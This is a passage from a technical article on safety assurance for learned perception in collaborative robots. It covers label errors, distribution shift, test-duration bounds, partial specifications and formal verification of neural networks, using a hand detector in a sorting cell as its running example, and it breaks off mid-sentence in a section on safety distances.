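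The models in these experiments are from 2020, and image classifiers have improved a lot since. The table also shows that the seed mattered less than pixelation. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, while the choice of copy usually made a difference of a few points. But even with newer models, equal scores on held-out data don't show which model will do better in situations the data do not contain.

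Later work has mostly examined how to allow for this. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, a 2025 workshop paper, simulates how variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines a prostate cancer model whose predicted risk sometimes moves in a direction clinicians would not expect. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidate models that fit equally well. An integrator with two equally good hand detectors would find such a test more useful than general advice to test more, if someone could make it work for camera images.

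### Rare and missing situations

Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 shows the operator reaching under the robot's arm to clear a jam. A random sample of 50,000 frames would contain about five such images. A detector that missed the hand in all five would lose 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, which nobody would notice. A random sample of 10,000 frames would have a 37% chance of containing none.

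Even a perfectly representative sample contains few jams, because jams are rare in practice. Developers can stage more, but only for situations they have thought of, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding data for rare cases can change how well the network handles other cases.

Evidence from industrial scenes is only suggestive. *iSafetyBench* (Abdullah, Rawat and Vyas, 2025) tested general-purpose models on videos of normal and hazardous work. In one clip, a forklift carried an unsafe load and a person was escaping from danger. Ovis2-8B, a leading model, identified the load but predicted a person walking on a moving conveyor belt instead of one escaping. Even the best models struggled with ordinary scenes too, so the rarity of hazards cannot fully explain the models' errors.

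A sample can also misrepresent common situations. If the developers record three colleagues during two weeks in summer, the data will lack winter light and most of the hands the robot will encounter. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) observes that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative without knowing the population's distribution. An integrator can divide the situations into groups, for example by glove type, work shift and lamp, and sample each group separately. This guarantees that the data includes every listed group, but someone has to identify the groups first.

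Groups with few examples are also hard to test. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a skin-disease classifier across skin types, but their test set had only 109 images of one type, less than 3% of the total. They considered that too few for a reliable result. Testing a hand detector mainly on its developers' own hands would have the same weakness.

Sensors cause a further mismatch, because many models for detecting people come from research on self-driving cars. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) describes an attempt to detect workers with a laser scanner mounted on a crane. The researchers labelled their own scans from the site, adapted existing models to the overhead view, and reported performance by distance so that users could see how far away the system remained usable. This approach seems sensible for robot cells, though data from one site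 may not suit another.

### Wrong labels and disputed ones

The labels discussed so far were correct, but researchers have measured how often labels for street scenes are wrong. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) rechecked the pedestrians in KITTI, a well-known set of images for self-driving research. It split the question "Is this a pedestrian?" into two. At least 11 people were asked whether each outlined object was a real human, and at least 11 were asked what the person was doing. The share who answered "human" was multiplied by the share who answered "walking, running or standing" to give the probability that the object was a pedestrian. For example, if 10 of 11 chose the first answer and 9 of 11 the second, the probability would be 0.74.

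At least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Even the best software for finding such errors missed up to 66% of them.

In a larger audit, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, rechecked all object classes in four data sets. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348, but this count includes tiny and half-hidden objects as well as regions that KITTI's creators had deliberately marked as "don't care". If only objects at least 40 pixels tall, on which at least 80% of the annotators' answers agreed, are counted, the missing labels fall to 2.4% of the original number. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) also suggests that KITTI is missing few labels for people. It corrected 97 KITTI images and added 430 boxes, of which 425 were cars, though it also adjusted 42 pedestrian boxes.

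The rate of missing labels in the same data set can be 2.4% or, under the looser criteria, 57.4%, and neither figure is wrong. To count errors in the ground truth, someone must first decide what a correct label is, and that decision requires part of the specification the labels were supposed to replace.

Delseny and colleagues use the word "pedestrian" to show how hard that decision is. A dictionary defines it as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. If the engineers write "person" instead, they have to define that word too, and looking it up leads to "human". Defining "hand" is hard in the same way, because someone has to decide whether a prosthesis or an empty glove on the belt counts.

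More annotators can measure such disagreement but cannot settle it. If six of eleven people see a hand in a blurred image, the robot still has to stop or carry on. A cautious integrator would make it stop if two people, or even one, saw a hand. Choosing that threshold is a decision about risk that the annotators' answers alone do not determine.

### Conditions that change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish changes over time, such as an ageing sensor or new fashions in clothing, from mismatches that exist from the first day because the developers used another camera or synthetic images. They give the example of electric scooter riders, who are missing from many data sets. A detector would generally classify them as pedestrians, although they move much faster.

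A hand in the sorting cell can look very different as the light changes. Adigun and colleagues give 100 to 10,000 lux as a possible range, from a dim corridor to a spot near a sunny window. A detector trained only in the middle of that range has no labelled examples at either end.

The clearest industrial figures come from inspecting products rather than detecting people. *SPARC* (2026) reports results for PatchCore, a method that flags defects in photographs. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random defective image above a random sound one, so guessing would give 50%. PatchCore scored 99.1% on MVTec AD, a standard benchmark, but 71.0% on AeBAD-S, where background, light and viewpoint differ between training and use. The two benchmarks also contain different objects and defects, which probably explains part of the drop, but comparisons within AeBAD-S still showed a substantial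 loss when the viewpoint changed. These tests did not measure hand detection, but a hand detector also has to work from pixels that change with the light and the camera's position.

### Errors that differ in harm

Standard training minimises the average error over the examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(N(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong an answer is. Every image has the same weight. Safety engineers, by contrast, usually calculate risk as exposure times severity. Abrecht and colleagues note that the data represent exposure through the frequency of each situation, but developers have to add severity themselves, for example through a weight on each term.

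Suppose a test uses 1,000 images from the sorting cell, of which 100 show a hand. Detector A misses five hands and makes no other mistakes. Detector B finds every hand but also reports a hand in 20 images that show only blocks. A is more accurate, at 99.5% to B's 98.0%, but its errors could injure someone, while B's only make the arm stop unnecessarily. If a missed hand counts fifty times as much as a false alarm, A's weighted error total is 250 and B's is 20. The factor of fifty has to come from a risk assessment, because it isn't in the labels.

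It is also hard to judge harm from the image. The drop from 57.4% to 2.4% in KITTI came largely from excluding small objects, which for a car are often far away and less urgent. In the sorting cell, a small object might be a fingertip next to the gripper.

### Why the test set shares the gaps

Developers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. A good result is evidence of average performance on future data from the same source, but it cannot expose a gap in that source. If none of the 50,000 images shows a gloved hand, the test images don't show one either. If the images do show gloved hands but the annotators consistently overlooked them, a detector that ignores gloved hands will score better than one that finds them.

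Missing labels carry over in the same way. In 2025, Penquitt and colleagues split KITTI's labelled images at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation. This should leave roughly the same share of missing labels in both parts, so comparing them would not reveal the gaps. In their 2026 audit, they found that correcting the labels changed the models' scores but left their ranking largely stable. A developer choosing the best of five detectors can therefore tolerate imperfect labels more easily than a manufacturer that has to declare an accuracy.

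A random split can also make the test too easy. At 30 frames a second, neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of some training frames in the test set. Cityscapes, another street data set, avoids one form of this problem by assigning each city to a single part. For a robot cell, developers could keep all the data from certain days or operators out of training. Holding out operators would test the detector on people it has not seen, but if a single team labels everything, the training and test labels will still share that team's definition of a hand.

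### How long must a failure-free test run?

Even with perfect labels and a representative sample, there is a limit to what testing can show. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous misses per hour. If misses occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

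$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Upper bound per hour | Failure-free hours | One cell, day and night | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/$n$, so the last row of the table would need 4.7 million hours. The calculation also assumes that the hours are independent and that the software and conditions stay the same. Hours from a hundred cells with the same lamps and gloves provide less evidence than the same number of independent hours.

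Even a flawless detector would face the same 342 years, because the bound describes what can be concluded from a record without failures. The formula works for images too. If a detector finds the hand in all 3,000 independent test images, the bound on its miss rate is 0.1%. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 0.1% would still allow a missed frame every 33 seconds on average.

Engineers can learn more from each hour of testing by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a jam occurs once in 100 hours, and the integrator wants dangerous misses during jams to stay below one in a million hours. The detector may then fail in at most one jam out of 10,000. Demonstrating this takes 30,000 staged jams without a failure, or 500 hours at one minute each. This is feasible, but the result covers only jams. It also depends on a good estimate of how often jams happen and on staged jams that resemble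 real ones.

### When the operator supplies the ground truth

In learning from demonstration, a robot learns a task from a person who performs it. CORAL learns this way from every block the operator sorts, and *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the cell in which the operator also corrects the robot with gestures. The operator's actions are the ground truth, so there is no separate reference for checking whether one of them is wrong.

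An operator's intention can be hard to recover from the training data. For example, an operator might put a red block in the blue box because the red box is full. The data records the block and the box but not the reason, so the classifier may learn to classify some red blocks as blue. Two operators might also follow different rules for blocks with two colours, and the classifier would then mix the two rules.

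Camilli and colleagues' risk model connects training during operation with poor learning, and physical contact with insufficient distance. Adigun and colleagues' paper on the same cell links these risks, since a classifier with poor accuracy could make the arm move unexpectedly and hit the operator. A wrong box is harmless in itself, but the arm may have to cross the operator's side of the belt to reach it. The protective stop should catch this if it doesn't rely on the same learned component.

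A safe demonstration does not guarantee that the learned movement will be safe either. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) cites an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstrator. The robot reached the goal, but its hand moved quite differently from the person's because its grip and hand structure differed. So even if someone has checked the demonstrated movement for hazards, they may have to check the learned one too.

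In a position paper, Eder and colleagues objected that the draft of ISO/TS 15066 required the robot, workplace and task to be finalised before the risk assessment, whereas a robot that learns on the job has no final task. The objection still seems relevant under the 2025 standard, because the application the integrator must assess includes the task program.

For CORAL, approval would apply to the classifier as it was that day, but by evening the operator may have added several hundred examples. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours restarts with each update, so it would never exceed the time between two blocks. A manufacturer could collect new examples and release them only after a fresh test, though this would make the system somewhat less flexible. Another option is to limit what the learning can change. If the arm has one fixed path to each of the three boxes, an integrator can assess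 all three paths in advance, and a new example can change only which path the arm takes.

### Can the data be the requirements?

Some engineers would object that this relies too much on specifications and too little on data. Delseny and colleagues, a working group with members from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railways, argue that a data set can add detail to written requirements and is sometimes the only way to specify a function. They therefore treat it as part of the specification and hold it to the same standards, including correctness, consistency and completeness. Abrecht and colleagues go further in one respect and count it as an advantage that neural networks need no explicit specification. If engineers could write down what a hand looks like, they could program a hand detector and would have little need to train one.

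This view is right that a single labelled image is an exact requirement that anyone can test. If a deployed detector misses a gloved hand, its developers can add the image to a permanent test set that every later version must pass. They can also review such examples, record who approved them and trace each one to a hazard. As Salay and colleagues accepted, it makes no sense to demand a complete specification of perception.

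Salay and Czarnecki are right that a training set does not replace a specification, because a specification also covers cases missing from the data. The working group's conditions lead to much the same conclusion. Its members want the data set to be complete, say that completeness requires representativeness, and concede that nobody can demonstrate representativeness when the population's distribution is unknown. They also warn that data can introduce unintended behaviour. If every hand in the images comes out of a blue sleeve, the network may learn to detect blue sleeves. They say it is an open problem how engineers could identify such behaviour and decide whether to accept it.

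Data can therefore show what a word such as "hand" means in particular images, but they are a poor guide to how far that meaning extends. Written requirements can supply some of what is missing. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) turn "identify pedestrians" into a rule that no bounding box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The rule sets a numerical limit for every image, but a person must still judge where the pedestrian ends.

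The rule works only if that judgement is right. Even under their stricter criteria, Penquitt and colleagues found 2,174 misplaced boxes in KITTI, equal to 5.5% of the original labels. When the reference box is wrong, a tester cannot tell whether the detector or the annotator has broken the 10% limit. A manufacturer that wants to use such a tolerance also has to specify how accurate the labels must be and pay someone to check them.

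## What can be stated formally about a learned component?

The 10% limit on bounding boxes applies to every image, although it leaves "pedestrian" undefined. A rule like this, when written in a formal language, is a partial specification, meaning that every correct behaviour satisfies it but it does not determine the output for every input. Salay and Czarnecki want engineers to write the strongest partial specification they can for a learned component, so that as little as possible depends on the examples.

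### Constraints on a hand detector

For an image $x$, let $N(x)$ be the detector's label, "hand" or "no hand", and let $B(x)$ be the box it draws around a hand. Salay and Czarnecki describe several kinds of constraint. The table gives an invented example of each for the sorting cell, where $C$ is a condition on the image, $g$ is a change to the image, and $g'$ is a change to the output.

| Kind | General form | Example |
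|---|---|---|
| Precondition and postcondition | If $x$ meets the precondition, $x$ and the output together meet the postcondition | If the mean brightness is between 20% and 80% of the maximum, any box lies inside the image and is at most 300 pixels wide |
| Sufficient condition | $C(x) \Rightarrow N(x) = \text{"hand"}$ | If the image shows a palm with five fingers attached, the answer is "hand" |
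| Necessary condition | $N(x) = \text{"hand"} \Rightarrow C(x)$ | The answer is "hand" only if the image shows an object shorter than 35 cm |
| Invariant | $N(g(x)) = N(x)$ | Brightening every pixel by 5% does not change the answer |
| Equivariant | $B(g(x)) = g'(B(x))$ | Shifting the image 10 pixels to the right shifts the box 10 pixels to the right |

A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial one must allow at least one and may allow several.

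Even a weak constraint helps during development and operation. The 300-pixel limit lets developers find labels that are probably wrong, such as a box that covers half the belt. They can also penalize violations during training and use a verification tool to check whether the finished network ever exceeds the limit. In operation, the controller can treat an oversized box as a fault and stop the arm.

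Such conditions can be wrong. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian, and that anything 8 feet or taller is not, but they say both rules hold only "with high likelihood". In the sorting cell, a wrong sufficient condition would cause needless stops, for example for an inflated rubber glove. A wrong necessary condition is more dangerous. If a hand holding a long screwdriver looks like a single 40 cm object, the rule in the table forbids the detector from reporting it.

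An invariant also needs a limit. One of Salay and Czarnecki's examples is that moving an image's content one pixel to the right should not change whether a classifier reports a pedestrian. If this held for every image, the classifier would still have to report a pedestrian after a thousand such shifts had moved the pedestrian out of the picture. Similarly, repeated brightening eventually turns every image white, so the rule about brightness needs a precondition that limits how bright the image may become. That limit cannot be derived from the rule itself.

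A detector that always answers "no hand" and never draws a box satisfies every example constraint in the table except the sufficient condition, which refers to palms and fingers. That condition is therefore the only one of them that rules out the most dangerous failure.

### The grounding problem

Logic can express that constraint precisely:

$$C(x) := \exists\, p, f_1, \dots, f_5 \text{ in } x: \; \text{Palm}(p) \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{5} \big(\text{Finger}(f_i) \wedge \text{Connected}(f_i, p)\big)$$

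with the addition that the five fingers are all different. But a program that checks this formula against an image first has to find a palm and five fingers, and nobody can fully define those either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Their own example describes a person in terms of legs, arms, a torso and a head, and each of those words is as hard to define in pixels as "person".

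One suggestion is a specification language closer to images, such as a wire-frame model of a body, which a program can fit to the pixels. One such technique, the deformable part model, has worked for detecting pedestrians. People can read and criticise such a model much more easily than a neural network. Developers still fit part of it to examples, though, so some of the dependence on data moves into the specification.

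Engineers can sometimes avoid an undefined term by writing a stronger requirement. Salay and Czarnecki point out that "detect obstacles within 10 metres" is stronger than "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" and much easier to specify. If no block in the sorting cell is taller than 10 cm, an integrator could require a stop whenever a depth sensor finds anything other than the robot arm more than 12 cm above the belt. A conventional program can check this without a definition of a hand. It would catch an arm reaching across the belt but miss a hand lying flat beside a block, so the learned detector would still be needed, but for fewer cases.

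Networks that receive measurements instead of images mostly avoid the grounding problem. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for it with five inputs, including the distance to another aircraft and the angles and speeds involved, and five possible pieces of advice. One of the nine properties the engineers formulated forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. They could express "directly ahead" as an interval of angles, but nobody could express "there is a hand under the arm" as an interval of pixel values.

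### What a verifier proves

Much of the research on verifying image classifiers therefore concerns a property that needs no such vocabulary. Local robustness means that every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a labelled example gets that example's label. For an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the requirement is

$$\text{for every } x: \quad \|x - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = y_i$$

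The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change in any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, each pixel may independently become brighter or darker by up to 5% of the full range. That covers faint sensor noise and a slight dimming of the lamp. It usually does not cover moving the hand a few pixels, because pixels at the hand's edge then change from skin to belt.

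A verifier is a program that tries to prove such properties. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task in terms of a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, all supplied by the user. The correct answer is "no" if some input meets the condition and leads to an unsafe output, and "yes" otherwise. To check local robustness, the user sets the input condition to allow only the permitted changes to $x_i$ and lists every label other than $y_i$ as unsafe.

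Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, explain the two main verification techniques. One turns the network into a set of constraints. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the larger of that sum and zero, so a few linear constraints describe it exactly. The verifier combines the constraints for all neurons with the statement that the output is unsafe, then searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, an image that the network gets wrong, and if there is none, the property holds for every permitted input. The search can take very long because the problem is NP-complete (*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, 2024), and no known method is fast in all cases.

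The other technique calculates bounds for a whole set of inputs at once. This is faster but can be inconclusive. Suppose an intermediate value $v$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the score for "hand" is $v + 0.1$, and the score for "no hand" is $v$. "Hand" always scores 0.1 higher. But a method that stores only the range of each score gets 0.6 to 0.8 for "hand" and 0.5 to 0.7 for "no hand". These ranges overlap, so the method cannot prove that "hand" scores higher.

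A successful proof covers infinitely many images, which no test can do, but it applies to a mathematical copy of the network. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers may calculate with real numbers while the network in use rounds its results, and that converting the network to the verifier's format can introduce further differences.

### When the examples become the specification

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, object that local robustness makes data the specification, because it extends each data point's label to a small neighbourhood and requires nothing elsewhere. They tested how much these neighbourhoods cover on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In an international competition for verifiers in 2021, the largest neighbourhood radius $\varepsilon$ for these images was 0.05. For every digit, even the two most similar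 images were considerably further apart than that.

A larger $\varepsilon$ does not solve the problem. One training image of a 1 had an altered copy at a distance of 0.2 that the network classified as an 8, while a test image of a 1 was much further away. So no neighbourhood around the training image could include the test image and still be free of errors. The paper concluded that certifying the neighbourhoods of all the training images would cover 0% of the test images. For the sorting cell, the proofs would cover 50,000 recorded images with a little noise added, but probably no new images.

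Their alternative uses the network's internal state. A neuron counts as active if its output is positive before the ReLU sets negative values to zero. For each digit, the team recorded which neurons were active for at least a share $\delta$ of the training images and which were inactive for at least that share. These two lists form the digit's activation pattern. An image follows the pattern if it switches every listed neuron the right way. The results for the digit 1 show the effect of $\delta$:

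| $\delta$ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

Lowering $\delta$ puts more neurons on the lists, so fewer images match. With $\delta$ = 0.99, a verifier proved that the network outputs the label 1 for every possible input that matches the pattern. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of 1s. (The paper's abstract gives 84% for MNIST as a whole, but adding up the results for all ten digits gives 78%.) With $\delta$ = 1, the pattern covers 99% of the 1s but also matches altered images that the network misclassifies.

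This improves on 0%, and the team cautiously calls the pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. The pattern has a basic weakness as a safety specification because it comes from the network under test. If a hand detector has learned to react to blue sleeves, the pattern for "hand" will include the neurons that react to them, and the proof will still succeed. The proof shows that the network is consistent, but not that it is right. Every software update that retrains the network would also require a new pattern, which would change the definition of a hand.

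In these experiments, a pattern could cover nearly all hands or a verifier could prove it safe, but not both. The method could still be useful while the robot is running. If an image follows a proven pattern, the proof supports the network's answer, and the controller can be more careful with other images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work by looking for minimal patterns, which fix fewer neurons and so cover more images.

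The networks were small, and the largest for MNIST had six layers of 256 neurons. The team also tried seven images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, on a network with 2,568 ReLUs. A verifier could prove three of the seven cases at ten times the original $\varepsilon$ when the team added a pattern for $\delta$ = 0.9 to the usual neighbourhood.

### Three substitutes for a definition

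Other researchers have looked outside the network for something to replace the missing definition of "hand". Each approach below uses a replacement that a computer can evaluate, but introduces an assumption that nobody has proved.

**A simulator.** Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, start from the fact that developers often train and test perception systems on artificial images. A simulator $g$ turns a configuration $s$ into an image. In the sorting cell, $s$ might contain the hand's position, the glove's colour and the brightness of the lamp. Whoever sets these values knows whether the image contains a hand and where. A perception network $p$ then has to recover the configuration from the image:

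$$\text{for every configuration } s: \quad \|s - p(g(s))\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, for example 1 cm in the hand's position. Engineers can leave out details that do not matter, such as the pattern on the wall. A proof would cover every image the simulator can produce, including combinations no tester thought of, like a white glove in front of a white block. It would not cover real images, so the user has to assume that the simulated ones are realistic and varied enough. If the simulator never produces loose sleeves, the proof would not show how the network handles them.

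The published demonstration is much simpler than a robot cell. White pixels on a black image stand for obstacles, and a network must signal a change of direction if any of them is in the bottom half. Even a 9 × 9 image has $2^{81}$ possible versions, about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$, so a proof would cover every case, which testing cannot do. The abstract of the 2019 version announces such a proof, but its experiments section leaves the results to a later version. The example also avoids the hard part, because a white pixel is easy to define without a simulator. Translating a realistic simulator into logic was still future work.

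**A second network.** Xie and colleagues let another network act as the definition. If $h$ is a network specially trained to recognise hands, the requirement for the detector $N$ becomes

$$\text{for every image } x: \quad h(x) = \text{"hand"} \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = \text{"hand"}$$

A verifier can check this property because both networks consist of the same kind of equations. The proof covers every possible image, real or not, but it shows only that $N$ outputs "hand" whenever $h$ does, so we have to assume that $h$ is right. Xie and colleagues advise training $h$ on different data from $N$, preferably with a different design, and suggest that regulators or notified bodies could supply such networks as references. If the annotators of both data sets overlooked gloved hands, the two networks could still agree perfectly while both miss them. The property also holds trivially if $h$ never outputs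 "hand", so $h$ would need thorough tests of its own.

The experiments covered 2,200 verification tasks with handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The verifier found a counterexample for every digit task except one, which ran out of time. For the traffic signs, it proved the property above for all the networks but found counterexamples to two other properties. By this count, 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof. The researchers had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, and they suspected that the proofs succeeded because the images were only 16 × 16 pixels. The network used to define a traffic sign had 15 hidden neurons.

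The counterexamples were useful in their own right. Ordinary verifiers often return images that look like random noise, which a developer can do little with. Xie and colleagues added a network that measures how closely an image resembles the training data and restricted the search to images that scored well, so the counterexamples looked like digits.

**A learned detector of input properties.** *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) examines a network developed by Audi that uses camera images to calculate the next point a car should drive to. The team wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". To express the condition, they trained a small classifier to recognise right-hand bends. Its inputs are the values of neurons close to the large network's output,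 so the verifier has to analyse only the last few layers, not the millions of neurons before them.

The team recorded each neuron's range over the training data and proved the property for values within those ranges, to exclude impossible neuron values. If a neuron varied between −0.1 and 0.6 in training, a monitor in the car has to warn when the neuron's value leaves that interval, because the proof no longer applies. The team sometimes had to record the differences between neighbouring neurons too, because the ranges alone allowed too many unrealistic combinations.

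They proved the statement about steering far to the left, subject to the monitor. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, and suspected the network itself was the reason. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the small classifier did little better than chance. The last layers had probably discarded that information because the network did not need it for its output. A hand detector should retain information about hands, but it may discard whether the operator is clearing a jam, in which case engineers could not easily use that as a condition.

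The unproved assumption is that the small classifier is right about every input. If it is not, Cheng and colleagues claim only a statistical guarantee of $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the probability that an image has the property and the classifier misses it. This guarantee also requires the network to behave safely on the training images that the classifier misses. The figure can mislead when the property is rare. Suppose a hand is under the arm in 1% of images and the classifier misses half of those. Then $\gamma$ is 0.005 and the guarantee is 99.5%, although the proof leaves out half of the dangerous images. An integrator should instead ask what share of the images with a hand under the arm the classifier misses, which is 50% here.

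| Substitute for the definition | What the proof covers | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Every image the simulator can produce | Simulated images are realistic and varied enough |
| Second network | Every image that the second network classifies as a hand | The second network is right |
| Learned detector of input properties | Every set of neuron values within the recorded ranges for which the detector reports the property | The detector is right about every input; a monitor reports values outside the ranges |

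The simulator's assumption is the easiest of the three to examine, because engineers can read the list of parameters and notice that loose sleeves are missing. It is also the hardest to turn into a proof. The other two approaches work with existing verifiers but rely on the accuracy of another learned component, which developers can establish only by testing on labelled data.

### If a human can see it

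People can recognise a hand without being able to define one, and engineers can use that ability to set limits. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) takes human perception as the standard for the reliability of machine vision. This suggests a way to complete the invariant about brightness. Let $g_s$ dim an image by an amount $s$, and let $s_{\text{human}}$ be the strongest dimming at which people still give the same answer as for the original. The requirement is then

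$$\text{for every image } x \text{ and every } s \le s_{\text{human}}: \quad N(g_s(x)) = N(x)$$

An integrator could measure $s_{\text{human}}$ by showing volunteers pictures from the cell at different levels of dimming and asking whether they see a hand. This gives a number that a program can use, without anyone having to define a hand. The same procedure works for blur, glare or dirt on the lens.

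Volunteers will disagree near the limit, so someone still has to decide how many of them must see the hand. A dark glove on a dark belt disappears sooner than a bare hand, so a single limit for all images will be too strict for the glove or too lenient for the bare hand. The invariant also allows a detector that misses a hand in good light to go on missing it in poor light. To prevent that, the integrator can replace $N(x)$ on the right-hand side with the correct label, but then the requirement applies only to labelled images.

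Matching human perception is the minimum for a safety function and may not be enough. If glare hides the operator's hand and no volunteer can find it in the image, the detector can miss the hand and still meet the requirement, but the arm can hit the hand. The integrator therefore needs another rule for images in which people can't find the hand, such as stopping the arm when the image is too dark or too bright to judge.

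### Languages for writing it down

Researchers have put more effort into verification tools than into languages for stating what the tools should prove. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, 16 regular sets of problems and 9 extended sets. The competition uses two common formats, ONNX for the networks and VNN-LIB for the properties, so any participating tool can attempt any problem.

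Cordeiro and colleagues find VNN-LIB inadequate for most of the ideas described above. It can refer to only one network at a time, so a second network cannot serve as the definition. It cannot refer to neurons inside the network, so it cannot express activation patterns. It also cannot refer to a data set, so a user has to write out the property for every example separately. The one-line formula for local robustness becomes a couple of thousand lines for a single small image. VNN-LIB also lacks a formally defined semantics, even though it is meant to remove ambiguity.

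Two newer languages fix much of this. CAISAR can handle several networks, load data sets, and translate one specification for many verifiers. Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers, but it can check before verification that images and networks have matching dimensions, and it can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the surrounding program. Cordeiro and colleagues also mention a language by Xie and colleagues and say that it has no implementation, but Xie and colleagues describe a prototype and give an address for its code.

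Neither language defines a hand. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually no mathematical description of the inputs a network will receive in use, and that the most common substitute is still a small region around each training example. They also describe an "embedding gap" between the real-world terms in which engineers state requirements, such as metres and hands, and the numbers entering and leaving the network, which a verifier works with. A mistake in translating between the two can make a correct proof irrelevant.

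Some tools generate specifications automatically. *AutoSpec* (2024) derives them from data, which saves labour but cannot reveal what the data leave out. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* derives them from reference algorithms, which are older programs that do the same job as the network. Experts can check these specifications against their knowledge of the field. Unlike activation patterns, the specifications also apply to other networks for the same task. This method suits computer systems such as those that control network traffic, but not hand detection, which has no reference algorithm good enough to learn from.

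The most recent proposal is to have foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models such as language models, write a first draft of formal requirements from regulations, manuals and accident reports. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for this. It cites TARGET, a system that turns traffic rules into a restricted formal language and then into simulated test drives. An integrator could try the same with a robot cell's risk assessment and operating instructions.

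Zheng and colleagues insist that such drafts are only candidates, and they list five checks:

- Syntax: the draft follows the rules of the formal language.
- Types: it does not, for example, compare a distance with a brightness.
- Satisfiability: at least one possible behaviour meets it.
- Traceability: each part goes back to a requirement on the whole system.
- Conformance: it agrees with how the system has been observed to behave.

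Programs can do much of this checking, but a bad specification can still pass. For example, the rule that brightening an image by any amount never changes the detector's answer is well formed and compares values of the same kind. It is satisfiable, since a detector could always answer "no hand", and an engineer could easily trace it to a requirement that the robot work in any light. Only the last check might expose the problem, and only if someone tries a nearly white image.

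The conformance check can also turn an existing fault into a requirement. If a detector has ignored gloved hands throughout a trial without an accident, a draft specification that defines hands as bare skin will agree with all the recorded data. Zheng and colleagues want each draft to state its source, its assumptions and the checks it has passed, so that human reviewers can examine it. To catch this fault, a reviewer would need to know that the operators wear gloves.

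## How does a safety distance become a requirement on a person detector?

Engineers can avoid part of the problem of defining a hand, which none of these methods solves, by starting from the robot instead of the image. They first state what the whole cell must never do, and then work out which detector errors the rest of the cell can tolerate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states its requirement this way, as a set of unsafe states that the overall system must avoid. In the sorting cell, a state would consist of the positions and speeds of the arm and the operator, which engineers can express in metres and seconds without referring to pixels. A state would be unsafe if the arm was touching the operator while moving.

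### How many frames can the detector miss?

In the example with a protective separation distance of 1.15 m, the operator walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves towards the operator at 1.0 m/s. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames a second and a learned detector looks for the operator in each of them. As long as the detector misses the operator, the controller does not brake and the gap keeps shrinking. Each missed frame costs

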